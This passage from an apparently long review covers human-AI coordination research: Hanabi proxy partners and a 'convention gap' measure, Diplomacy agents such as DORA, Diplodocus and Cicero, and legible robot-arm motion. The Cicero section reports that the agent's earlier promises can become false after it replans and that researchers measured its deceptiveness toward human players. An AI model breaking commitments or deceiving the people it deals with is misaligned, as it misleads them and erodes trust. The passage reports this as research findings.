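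Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies still played like people. In recorded two-player games that the clones had not trained on, the proxies' most likely move matched the human move 63 per cent of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones' had. When the proxies could give a hint, they did so on 45 or 48 per cent of their turns, compared with 47 per cent in the human games. Unlike the 2019 Overcooked proxy, they had a memory of the game, so they could respond to a partner's unexpected habits. But all these checks relied on recordings and simulations. The researchers had not tested the proxies in live play with people, which they said was the only way to finally validate them.

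The researchers kept the proxies on their own server so that other teams couldn't tailor agents to them. They released only 1,858 of the two-player games and 1,221 of the three-player games for training. Each team registers its agent and gets one run of 1,000 games. The first two-player results are below. The last column measures each agent's error in predicting human moves in unseen games, so lower is better.

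| Agent | Used the released human games | Mean score | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | No | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved in the same way as the proxies | Yes | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
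| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | No | 9.91 | 0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 5.43 | 0 | not tested |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a general-purpose language model with no special training in Hanabi, and the researchers ran it for only 100 games.

### Failed games and scarce data

Other-Play's median of 19 means that at least half of its games ended with 19 points or more, but its mean was only 13.91. The challenge gives no points to a team that loses its third life, however many cards it has played. If Other-Play's non-zero games averaged 20 points, a reasonable assumption given the median, about 30 per cent of its games must have ended with zero, because 0.7 × 20 = 14. So its typical game with the proxies went fairly well, but it also failed completely quite often. The off-belief agent's mean and median are only about a point apart, which suggests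 that such failures were much rarer.

The plain clone predicted human moves better than any other agent in the table but was the worst partner. It had learned from successful games, none of which scored below 13. Once a game went wrong, it met situations that were rare in those recordings and that it had barely learned to handle. Its median of zero means that at least half of its games ended with all lives lost. The best response to a clone predicted human moves very badly but scored 19.41 with the proxies. An agent doesn't have to copy people's moves to work with them, as long as it can handle the moves they make.

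Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't make good use of a small amount of human data, since off-belief learning did better without any. Human data did help when there was plenty of it, as a best response to a clone trained on all the games averaged 22.59 with the proxies, close to the 22.76 the proxies averaged with each other. That agent had an advantage, though, because its training partner had learned from the same games as the proxies.

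The ranking changed with three players. DeepSeek-R1 came first, with 14.62 points when the researchers described the conventions to it and 14.38 when they didn't. The improved clone scored 14.03, Other-Play 12.87 and the best response to a clone 11.89. Off-belief learning was left out because the researchers didn't have a trained three-player version.

### The convention gap

Scores don't show how much a team relies on hints meaning more than they literally state. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, proposed a way to detect this. Whenever a player plays a card, they calculate how likely it would be to fail if the player knew only what the hints literally revealed and which cards were in view. They average this over many plays and subtract the share that actually failed:

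convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

One of their examples shows how the calculation works. Suppose hints have narrowed Ben's card down to a red or blue card with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. In Ann's hand and the discard pile, Ben can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. There is also a blue 2 and a blue 3 in the stack. The deck has two copies of every 2, 3 and 4 and one of every 5, which leaves these copies out of his sight:

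| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Ben drew his other cards after the hints, so he knows nothing about them that would change the odds. His card is equally likely to be any of the eight remaining copies, and only the red 2 and the two blue 4s are playable. The literal failure probability is therefore 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If players in such situations fail less often, the difference contributes to a positive gap.

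Fukushima and colleagues applied this measure to 425 recent games between people on Hanab Live, 2,035 earlier games between people and rule-based agents, and 4,900 simulated games between rule-based agents.

| Whose plays | Average literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
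| Rule-based agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

When people with human partners played a card, it failed 5.3 per cent of the time. The card with the lowest literal failure probability on those turns would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, so these players didn't succeed simply by playing the card that looked safest.

The people with AI partners had each played with one or more of three agents. Two of these, Full and Intentional, chose hints by considering how the person would respond. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering this. People took similar literal risks with all three, between 38 and 41 per cent on average, but their cards failed 14.4 per cent of the time with Full, 17.6 per cent with Intentional and 34.4 per cent with Outer. The gap between literal risk and failure rate was 24.1 points with Full and 6.2 with Outer. This difference persisted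 when the researchers compared the same people's games with both agents.

Outer's hints were the most informative by one measure, ruling out an average of 39 per cent of the remaining possibilities for the cards in a person's hand, compared with about 36 per cent for the others. But only 44 per cent of the cards that Outer pointed out were playable, compared with 57 per cent for Full and 59 per cent for Intentional. A person who took Outer's hints as invitations to play those cards would often have been wrong.

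Off-belief agents can run into the same problem. Fukushima and Puphal paired level-5 agents, which rely heavily on conventions, with level-1 agents, which don't. When a level-5 agent played a card right after its partner gave a colour hint about it, the play failed about 1 per cent of the time if the partner was a copy and 13.3 per cent of the time if the partner was a level-1 agent. The mixed pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents averaged.

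### What a gap does not prove

A positive gap doesn't show that two players share a convention. Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap should be zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices revealed more than their literal content. But this could happen just because the partner likes to point out playable cards. In simulations, a rule-based agent that played hinted cards reached a gap of 15.5 points with such a partner. People on Hanab Live may also have got extra information from a chat or from how long their partner hesitated, and the recordings can't rule this out.

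A gap near zero doesn't show that hints meant nothing beyond their literal content, either. In the simulated games, literal information alone guaranteed success for 82 per cent of the cards that agents played. Such plays always have a gap of zero, whatever the partner intended. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out. People with AI partners had a positive overall gap, but when they played cards that no hint had touched, 84 per cent failed, more than the 72 per cent predicted from literal information.

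A larger gap also doesn't mean better play. Full had a gap of 16.9 points on its own plays, but 15 per cent of those plays failed. Outer and Intentional almost never played a card that could fail, so they had a gap of zero and hardly any failures.

The human pairs were also atypical because they came from a community that teaches its conventions, so the gap might be much smaller among casual players. In the games with AI partners, two people made 53 per cent of the human plays, but the gap was still 14.6 points when every participant had equal weight.

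### Where people still do better than the agents

In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal used the gap to find where human conventions differ from those of off-belief agents. The gap was 21.7 points for level-5 agents, not far below the 26.2 for human pairs. These agents averaged 24.16 points per game and the human games averaged 18.52, but the human average includes players of all levels and counts every game with three lost lives as zero.

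In the most common situations, people and agents were very similar. When a player immediately played a card their partner had just identified by colour, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level-5 agents. Both had come to treat a colour hint as a signal to play the card, even though the hint doesn't reveal its rank.

The human advantage was concentrated in plays that followed a hint about a different card. When that hint was about colour, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level-5 agents. The clearest cases were 193 plays in which people played a card that no hint had touched. Based on literal information alone, 69.6 per cent of these cards were expected to fail, but only 5.7 per cent did. Fukushima and Puphal note that this matches the finesse. Plays after a colour hint about another card made up 2.64 per cent of people's plays, nearly ten times the share for level-5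 agents.

The same pattern appeared in the two-player games released for the 2025 challenge. The gap after a colour hint about another card was 48.9 points, and the overall gap was 27.6. These were different games from the same community, so they support the finding only for players who have learned the H-Group's system.

Off-belief learning may be unable to develop this convention. If agents at one level never use a hint about one card to make their partner play another, agents at the next level have no reason to read a hint that way, because they expect a partner from the level below. Fukushima and Puphal offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it directly.

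Imitating people may not solve the problem, because these plays are rare even in human games. Clones trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with the agents but lost the ones that only people used. The challenge's proxies went through further training after cloning, but they may have the same weakness. If they do, an agent could score well with them without learning to respond to a finesse.

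## Diplomacy: keeping strong play close to human play

All players share one score in Overcooked and Hanabi, but in the board game Diplomacy only one player can win outright, and winning without help from rivals is very hard. An agent playing with people has to judge whom to help and whether they will return the favour, and coordinate its moves with theirs. Diplomacy is therefore a good test of whether the trouble with self-play extends beyond common-payoff games.

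### Seven players and the support order

Each of the seven players controls a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and whoever gets 18 centres wins. On every turn, all players write an order for each of their units, then reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit.

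All units are equally strong, so one unit normally can't drive out another. With a second unit in support, the attack is two against one and succeeds. The supporting unit can belong to a different player, but its order must match the move exactly. Suppose Russia holds Sweden, and Germany and England each have a fleet next to it. If one attacks and the other supports, they take Sweden. If both attack or both support, Russia keeps it. This is much like the unmarked road, except that Germany and England also have opposed interests, because whoever moves in gets the centre.

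Many studies use no-press Diplomacy, which bans messages, so players can signal only through their orders. Games often end in a draw, and a common scoring rule then splits the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66, 23 and 11 per cent. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3 per cent.

### DORA: superhuman with one opponent, average or worse with six

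In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA uses a neural network to propose a short list for each player. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium among the listed options, using a second network to estimate how good each resulting position is. During training, it also tried changing the orders of neighbouring units and added any better combinations to the list.

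In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against some of the best players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It averaged 87 per cent of the points, or 78 per cent after adjusting for luck. Self-play suits this kind of game because the two players have opposed interests.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a network trained on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot also learned from human games but looks one turn ahead before choosing its orders. The "human-started" agent began with networks trained on human games, then improved through self-play.

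| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11 per cent among SearchBots doesn't show that it was simply the weaker player. If it were, SearchBot should have done well among six DORAs, but it got almost nothing. The two runs of DORA are even clearer evidence, because they came from the same method and yet each did badly among copies of the other.

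Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that Diplomacy probably has many equilibria and that self-play settles on one that people don't use. In the Swedish example, that might mean counting on Germany to attack where people would expect England to. The agents only approximate equilibria, so this is an interpretation of the scores, not a proof. A lone outsider is also at some disadvantage among six copies of another agent that share the same habits, but it can overcome this, as the human-started agent did among the SearchBots.

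### Pulling the search towards human play

Imitating people is the obvious alternative, but a network that only imitates tends to be weaker than the people it learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found this pattern in chess and Go as well, and suggested that strong players plan ahead in ways that imitation alone doesn't capture. Their method, piKL, adds planning but makes it costly to depart from human habits. Each player looks for the policy π that maximises

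u(π) − λ·D(π‖τ)

where u is the player's expected score given what the others do. The policy τ, called the anchor, comes from behaviour cloning on human games. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if π and τ are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets how much this counts. If the other players' choices are fixed, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

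where Q(a) is the value of action a. In words, an action's probability is proportional to how often people choose it, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value.

Suppose people choose a common action with value 1.0 90 per cent of the time and a rare action with value 1.2 the other 10 per cent. With λ = 0.5, the common action has weight 0.9 × e² ≈ 6.65 and the rare one has weight 0.1 × e²·⁴ ≈ 1.10, so the common action's probability is 6.65/7.75, or about 0.86. With λ = 0.1, the exponents become 10 and 12, and the probability falls to about 0.55. With λ = 0.05, it is about 0.14. Play is therefore close to imitation when λ is large and close to pure score-seeking when λ is small.

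In a real game, the value of an action depends on what everyone else does, so piKL calculates policies for all the players together. It repeatedly estimates the value of each player's options given the others' recent choices, updates the probabilities of those options, and averages them with the probabilities from earlier iterations. This produces a prediction for every player and a plan for the agent. To keep the calculation manageable, Jacob and colleagues considered at most 30 likely actions per player.

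The researchers measured how well each version of the agent predicted human orders in 226 recorded games and how well it scored against six imitators. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat ordinary search by about 5 per cent in score and about 6 per cent in prediction accuracy. So keeping the agent slightly closer to human play made it a little stronger, perhaps because it expected more realistic moves from the other players. DORA predicted only 29.1 per cent of human orders. The agent that started from human games predicted 37.8 per cent, so that start had not kept its play close to human play.

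Jacob and colleagues also got good results with this kind of penalty in Hanabi, where Dizdarević and colleagues later used a similar one to build their human proxies.

### Two hundred games without messages

In 2022, the same research group also applied the idea during self-play training, producing an agent called Diplodocus (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). Because people differ in how closely they stick to usual moves, Diplodocus predicts players using a range of λ values, from 0.0001 to 0.1. For its own orders, it uses 0.0001 after the first turn, which gives it much more freedom while still allowing for partners and rivals who mostly play as people do.

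The researchers organised a tournament of 200 games for 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, and four different agents played 50 games each. Players were anonymous, and the people knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which one. They were paid by the hour so that they had less reason to collude. Turns lasted five minutes, and games ended at a random point so that nobody could plan for the last turn.

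Two of the four agents were versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ. The third was DORA, and the fourth was BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to a clone of human players, much like the clone-trained agent in Overcooked. The ranking below covers the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its Elo ratings adjust for the strength of the opposition and for which power a player controlled.

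| Rank | Player | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Best-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 6 | BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The standard errors, shown as ± figures, are large. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much more convincing. Even so, DORA's 13 per cent is close to an equal share, so self-play produced a roughly average player here, whereas it had produced a superhuman one in the two-player game.

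The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot was clearer in further games among agents. In a varied pool, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot adapted too closely to its clone, which makes bad mistakes more often than people do.

Three expert players also reviewed anonymised games by each agent. One said that DORA tried to cooperate but seemed to misjudge what people would do. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack, apparently without allowing for a player who wants revenge even when it brings no advantage. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, which the same expert thought was equivalent to signalling nothing. All three experts chose a Diplodocus agent as their preferred partner, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", while another called it "exceptional".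 Two experts also disliked how Diplodocus-High handled alliances, and one of them said it often kept proposing its favoured alliance after another player declined it.

### Cicero: making the messages fit the moves

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. Self-play is even less suitable here because agents that train only with each other would have no reason to negotiate in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues combined a version of piKL with a language model to build an agent called Cicero. They had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, including about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 of them.

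The link between moves and messages is what the paper calls an intent, a set of planned actions for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero produces a message in three steps:

1. The planner predicts what everyone will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It chooses an action for Cicero. From the actions that the other player might plausibly take, it picks the one that would help Cicero most.
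2. The language model writes a message that fits both actions. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, it might ask for that support.
3. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, that make the planned actions less likely, or that would hurt Cicero by giving away too much.

For this to work, the language model had to learn how messages relate to plans. The moves that players made were not reliable labels, because senders sometimes lied or changed their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model on exchanges that appeared truthful. For each message, this model predicted what the two players would do if the conversation ended there. In a small test, these labels matched the content of the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

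Experts judged unfiltered messages from 126 situations and found that 93 per cent of Cicero's fitted its plan, compared with 76 per cent of those from a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. In another test, the filter for contradictions caught only 65 per cent of contradictory messages.

Messages from other players also affect Cicero's plans, because the anchor τ depends on the conversation. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will withdraw a fleet, and it pulls back its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and prepares for one. If England asks Cicero to leave two important provinces, Cicero refuses, because the planner still checks the value of each move.

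Cicero bases each message on the action it intends at that moment, so it is largely honest when it writes. But it replans after every message it sends or receives and plays the latest plan, so an earlier promise can become false. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts any such case as a broken commitment, even if the player didn't mean to deceive. An ally who has already ordered support for the old move still wastes that order.

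### Forty league games, and what the messages added

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 participants who played at least five. The other players didn't know they were playing with an AI, and Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages suggesting that any of them believed it.

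Wongkamjan and colleagues studied the negotiation more closely in two dozen new games, asking people to say which players they thought were AI and which messages were lies. Cicero won nearly every game, but people could reliably identify it. The researchers describe its messages as more transactional than those of top players, who put more effort into building alliances. They also found Cicero less persuasive and less deceptive than people. Being asked to look for an AI probably made Cicero easier to spot than it had been in the league.

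They also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful form of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. This suggests that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. However, copies of one agent already share the same habits, so they have less to settle through messages than they would with people.

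Cicero's developers acknowledged a related limit. The system treats a conversation only as information about the current turn's moves and doesn't model how its messages will affect relationships later in the game. A person who feels let down may remember it for several turns, but human-regularised planning captures this only as far as it shows in the recorded moves.

### Human errors and missing data

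Anchoring to human play also preserves bad human habits. In the worked example, the common action was the worse one, but at λ = 0.5 the agent still chose it 86 per cent of the time. A smaller λ would correct this, but it would also make the agent less reliable at following conventions that are useful only because people follow them. The formula can't distinguish these conventions from bad habits, since both appear as a high human frequency. The value estimates have to distinguish them, and they can do so only if they correctly predict how people will respond.

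The same problem arises when robots learn from human demonstrations. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives the example of a person who tries to show a robot how to hit a puck and misses. Its method is designed to infer what the teacher meant instead of copying every movement. Such inference is plausible when all the examples serve one simple purpose, but it is harder in Diplomacy, where an odd order might be a mistake, a signal or the start of a betrayal.

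Imitation is also least reliable in situations that are rare in the recordings. The Hanabi clones had this weakness, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes it in robots too. In piKL, a poor anchor does the most harm when λ is large. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, piKL never chooses it, however high its value, and even a very small probability may keep the action off the short list of candidates.

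General language models have learned from a lot of human writing, but this may not make up for missing game records. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that such models initially gave invalid support orders and told their units to hold far too often, perhaps because they had seen little about Diplomacy strategy. One small model, Mistral-Small, held with 58.9 per cent of its orders, and instructions to take more risks reduced this to 40.8 per cent. Newer models may do better, but instructions to attack don't replace records of what human allies expect.

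Some tasks may need far less human data than Diplomacy had. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied a similar penalty to simulated driving. With 30 minutes of human driving as the anchor, the agent's at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. With ten minutes, it fell to 1.4 per cent, but the agent's total collision rate rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent. The human drivers in these tests were recordings that could not react to the agent.

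## Robot arms: motion that shows people the goal

The Diplomacy agents worked better with people when they stayed close to what people usually do, but a robot arm may sometimes have to move in a way people don't expect. Suppose two cups stand side by side on a table, and a person is waiting to see which one the robot reaches for so that they can take the other. The person would expect the arm to go straight to its cup, but for the first half of the movement, a straight reach looks much the same for either cup. If the arm first swings out to the right, the person can tell sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand cup.

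*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion that can conflict and proposes a mathematical model of each. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

### How an observer infers the goal

Bayes' rule connects the two. If ξ is the motion so far and G is a possible goal, then

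P(G | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | G) · P(G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was before the arm moved, and P(ξ | G) is how likely motion ξ would be if G were the goal. Predictable motion maximizes P(ξ | G) for the true goal. Legible motion maximizes P(G | ξ), which is how likely the observer thinks the true goal is after seeing the motion. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, point out that a motion can be both predictable and legible if it follows an efficient path to the true goal that would make no sense for any other goal. For example, if two cups were at opposite ends of a table, reaching straight for one would be both.

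To calculate P(ξ | G), Dragan and her co-authors assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient. They gave each movement a cost, such as the arm's squared velocity added up over the whole movement, and treated cheaper movements as more likely. For a partly finished movement from S to Q, this gives

P(G | ξ) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C(ξ) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

where C(ξ) is the cost so far and V_G is the cost of the cheapest path to G from a given point. The part in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching G through Q instead of going there directly.

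Here is an invented example. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup, a direct path to either cup costs 10, and the observer thinks at first that both are equally likely. Halfway along the direct path to the right-hand cup, the total cost through that point is 10 for the right-hand cup and 10.5 for the left-hand one. The extra costs are 0 and 0.5, so the right-hand cup has probability

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e^−0.5) = 1 / 1.607 ≈ 0.62

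On an exaggerated path, the totals are 10.6 and 12.4. The swing has made both cups more expensive to reach, but the left-hand one much more so:

e^−0.6 / (e^−0.6 + e^−2.4) = 0.549 / 0.640 ≈ 0.86

A single moment doesn't show how legible the whole movement is, so the legibility score averages the true goal's probability over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and f(t) gives more weight to earlier moments, because by the end almost any movement makes the goal clear. Suppose we check three moments in the example, with weights of 3, 2 and 1.

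| Share of the movement completed | Weight | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| One half | 2 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Weighted average | | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The exaggerated path is more legible but less predictable. Someone who knew the goal would consider it 0.55 (e^−0.6) times as likely as the direct path. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still uses both definitions and repeats the warning that exaggeration can increase legibility while reducing predictability.

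People can understand the swing without agreeing on its meaning beforehand, unlike the private codes that self-play agents develop in Hanabi. Anyone who expects efficient movement can see that the swing would be an odd way to reach the left-hand cup.

### Filling tea orders beside a robot

Experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa then tested paths that a planner had optimised for the legibility score. Novices could read the robot's goal significantly better from these paths, as long as the exaggeration stayed within a limit. In the 2013 studies, people watched videos online and did not work with the robot.

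*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this helps in a shared task. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a cup, and the person gathered ingredients from colour-coded bins. The right ingredients depended on the cup's colour, so people had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for before they could start.

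Each round had four orders. People knew the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so they only had to guess on the first and third orders. The third was harder to guess because the front cups stood well apart, while the back cups were closer together and further from the robot.

After a practice round, each participant did one round with each of three kinds of motion: legible, predictable and "functional". Functional motion only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. Its planner searches randomly and produces a different path each time, so the researchers generated several paths and used the least legible. The functional results therefore show roughly the worst case for such motion rather than the typical one.

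The main measure was coordination time, which ran from when the arm started moving until the person named the right cup or began reaching for the right ingredients. On the third order, coordination time was 33 per cent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others (p < .0001). On the first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as one would expect with the cups so far apart.

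People did not finish the third order significantly sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .27), although 15 of the 18 took less time. Some who identified the cup early hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. All the movements lasted equally long, so the longer path of legible motion could not slow the team down, as it could with a robot that has a speed limit.

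People rated functional motion below predictable and legible motion on every scale, including fluency, trust and comfort. Legible motion tended to get higher ratings than predictable motion, but none of those differences was significant. For example, agreement that it was easy to tell what the robot was reaching for averaged 6.61 out of 7 with legible motion and 6 with predictable motion. But when people compared the three directly and said which was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred, legible motion scored significantly higher than predictable motion (p < .01), and 12 of the 18 people preferred it.

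People also tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable, though the researchers had expected the direct reach to score higher. Some described the direct reach as inefficient. In an online follow-up, 16 people who did not have to infer anything thought about how the robot would move, then watched videos of both reaches. They chose the direct reach as the better match about 70 per cent of the time. People who had to coordinate with the robot seem to have come to believe that they had expected whichever motion helped them. Asking a partner afterwards whether the robot moved as expected is therefore a poor way to find out what they expected.

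People also saw intentions in the functional motion, although its odd turns came from a random search. One person said the robot "tricked me", and another thought it was playing on purpose.

### When the person is not the observer in the formula

In all these calculations, P(G | ξ) is the designer's estimate of what a person would think. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that earlier methods relied on observer models that researchers wrote by hand. If the model is wrong, a movement can get a high legibility score and still leave the person beside the robot unsure of its goal.

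Too much exaggeration is the simplest case. Suppose the arm swings so far to the right that the total costs are 16 for the right-hand cup and 20 for the left-hand one. The formula gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.98, because with two equally likely goals only the difference between the costs matters. But an efficient robot would never take a path with a cost of 16 to a cup it could reach at a cost of 10, so a person might well conclude that it is broken or has some other goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how surprising the motion could be. Beyond that limit, the novices found the movement confusing and became significantly less confident about the robot's intent. The limit depends on how people react, so it can't be derived from the formula alone.

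The formula also considers only the goals on the designer's list. Suppose there is a teapot further to the right, which the designer left out because the robot never picks it up, but the person doesn't know that. The swing is exactly how an efficient robot would reach for the teapot, so the teapot's extra cost is 0. The person then gives the right-hand cup a probability of

0.549 / (0.549 + 0.091 + 1) ≈ 0.33

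and the teapot about 0.61. If going through the halfway point of the direct path would add 0.9 to the cost of reaching the teapot, the direct path would have given the right-hand cup about 0.50. In this case, the exaggeration that the designer added to help the person has misled them. *Legibot* (2024), which plans motion for a robot delivering items to people, takes the people it detects nearby as the possible goals. That is reasonable for deliveries, but an onlooker may suspect that the robot is heading for a door or a table.

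The observer's viewpoint can also make the motion less clear. The swing is easy to see from across the table but harder to judge from the right-hand end, where the cups are almost in line and the arm mostly moves towards the observer. The robot's own body may hide its hand. *Legibot* therefore takes into account each observer's position and the direction they are facing, and *SLOT-V* describes a method that calculates legibility from the observer's point of view and accounts for objects that block it. Both methods require the robot to know where the person is looking.

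Finally, the person may judge efficiency differently from the designer. Suppose a hot kettle sits to the left of the cups, and the person assumes that a careful robot would keep well to the right whichever cup it was reaching for. For this person, the swing might add 0.1 to the cost of reaching the right-hand cup and 0.3 to the cost of reaching the left-hand one. The person would then give the right-hand cup a probability of only 0.55, while the designer's model still gives it 0.86.

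Researchers do not agree on the cost either. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues used squared velocity, while *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives path length as an example. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) measures legibility by the path's curvature, with gentler curves scoring higher. That measure would probably rate the direct reach as more legible than the swing, reversing the ranking in the cup example.

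*SLOT-V* proposes learning the observer model from data instead of writing it by hand. This is much like replacing an assumed partner in Overcooked with one trained to imitate human players. It probably has the same weakness, since a model learned from people sitting across the table may be of little use with someone sitting at the end of it.

### Explicable planning

In the kettle example, the person was wrong about the robot's costs. Research on explicable planning deals with this kind of mismatch across whole plans. The robot has a model of its own abilities and costs, which *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) writes as P_R, and an estimate of how the person models it, P_R^H. An explicable plan makes sense under the person's model, even if the robot's own model contains a lower-cost plan.

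Suppose a worn elbow joint makes the direct reach take the robot 14 units of effort, while a high loop over the table takes 11. The person doesn't know about the joint and thinks the direct reach takes 10 and the loop 15. A robot that considers only its own effort will take the loop, which will look strange to the person. A robot that plans explicably will use 3 more units to make the direct reach, which the person expects.

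The robot's other option is to take the loop and tell the person about the joint. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* treats explanation and expected behaviour as two ways to align the person's model with the robot's. Behaviour that fits the person's expectations should need no further explanation, but an optimal plan may need one if it doesn't fit.

Explicability is close to predictability, since both compare the robot's behaviour with what a person expects from it. Explicable behaviour isn't always legible, though. The direct reach is explicable, but the person still can't tell early on which cup the robot is reaching for. Explicability also depends on P_R^H matching what the person believes about the robot. A technician who knew about the worn joint would expect the loop and be puzzled by the direct reach.

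Legibility applies to whole plans too. A robot making tea could show which drink it is making by taking out a tea bag before it boils water, which both tea and coffee need. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier work on such plans in which the planner and the observer represent the task differently. This allows for cases where a person sees the robot open a cupboard but not what it takes out.

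### Supervising and steering an arm

Two recent experiments tested legible arms in tasks where people could act on what they inferred. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. People could take hold of the arm and move it if they thought it was about to make a mistake. The arm headed for the right hole in either 25 or 75 per cent of its 64 attempts. The researchers used the legibility score to compute paths that were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

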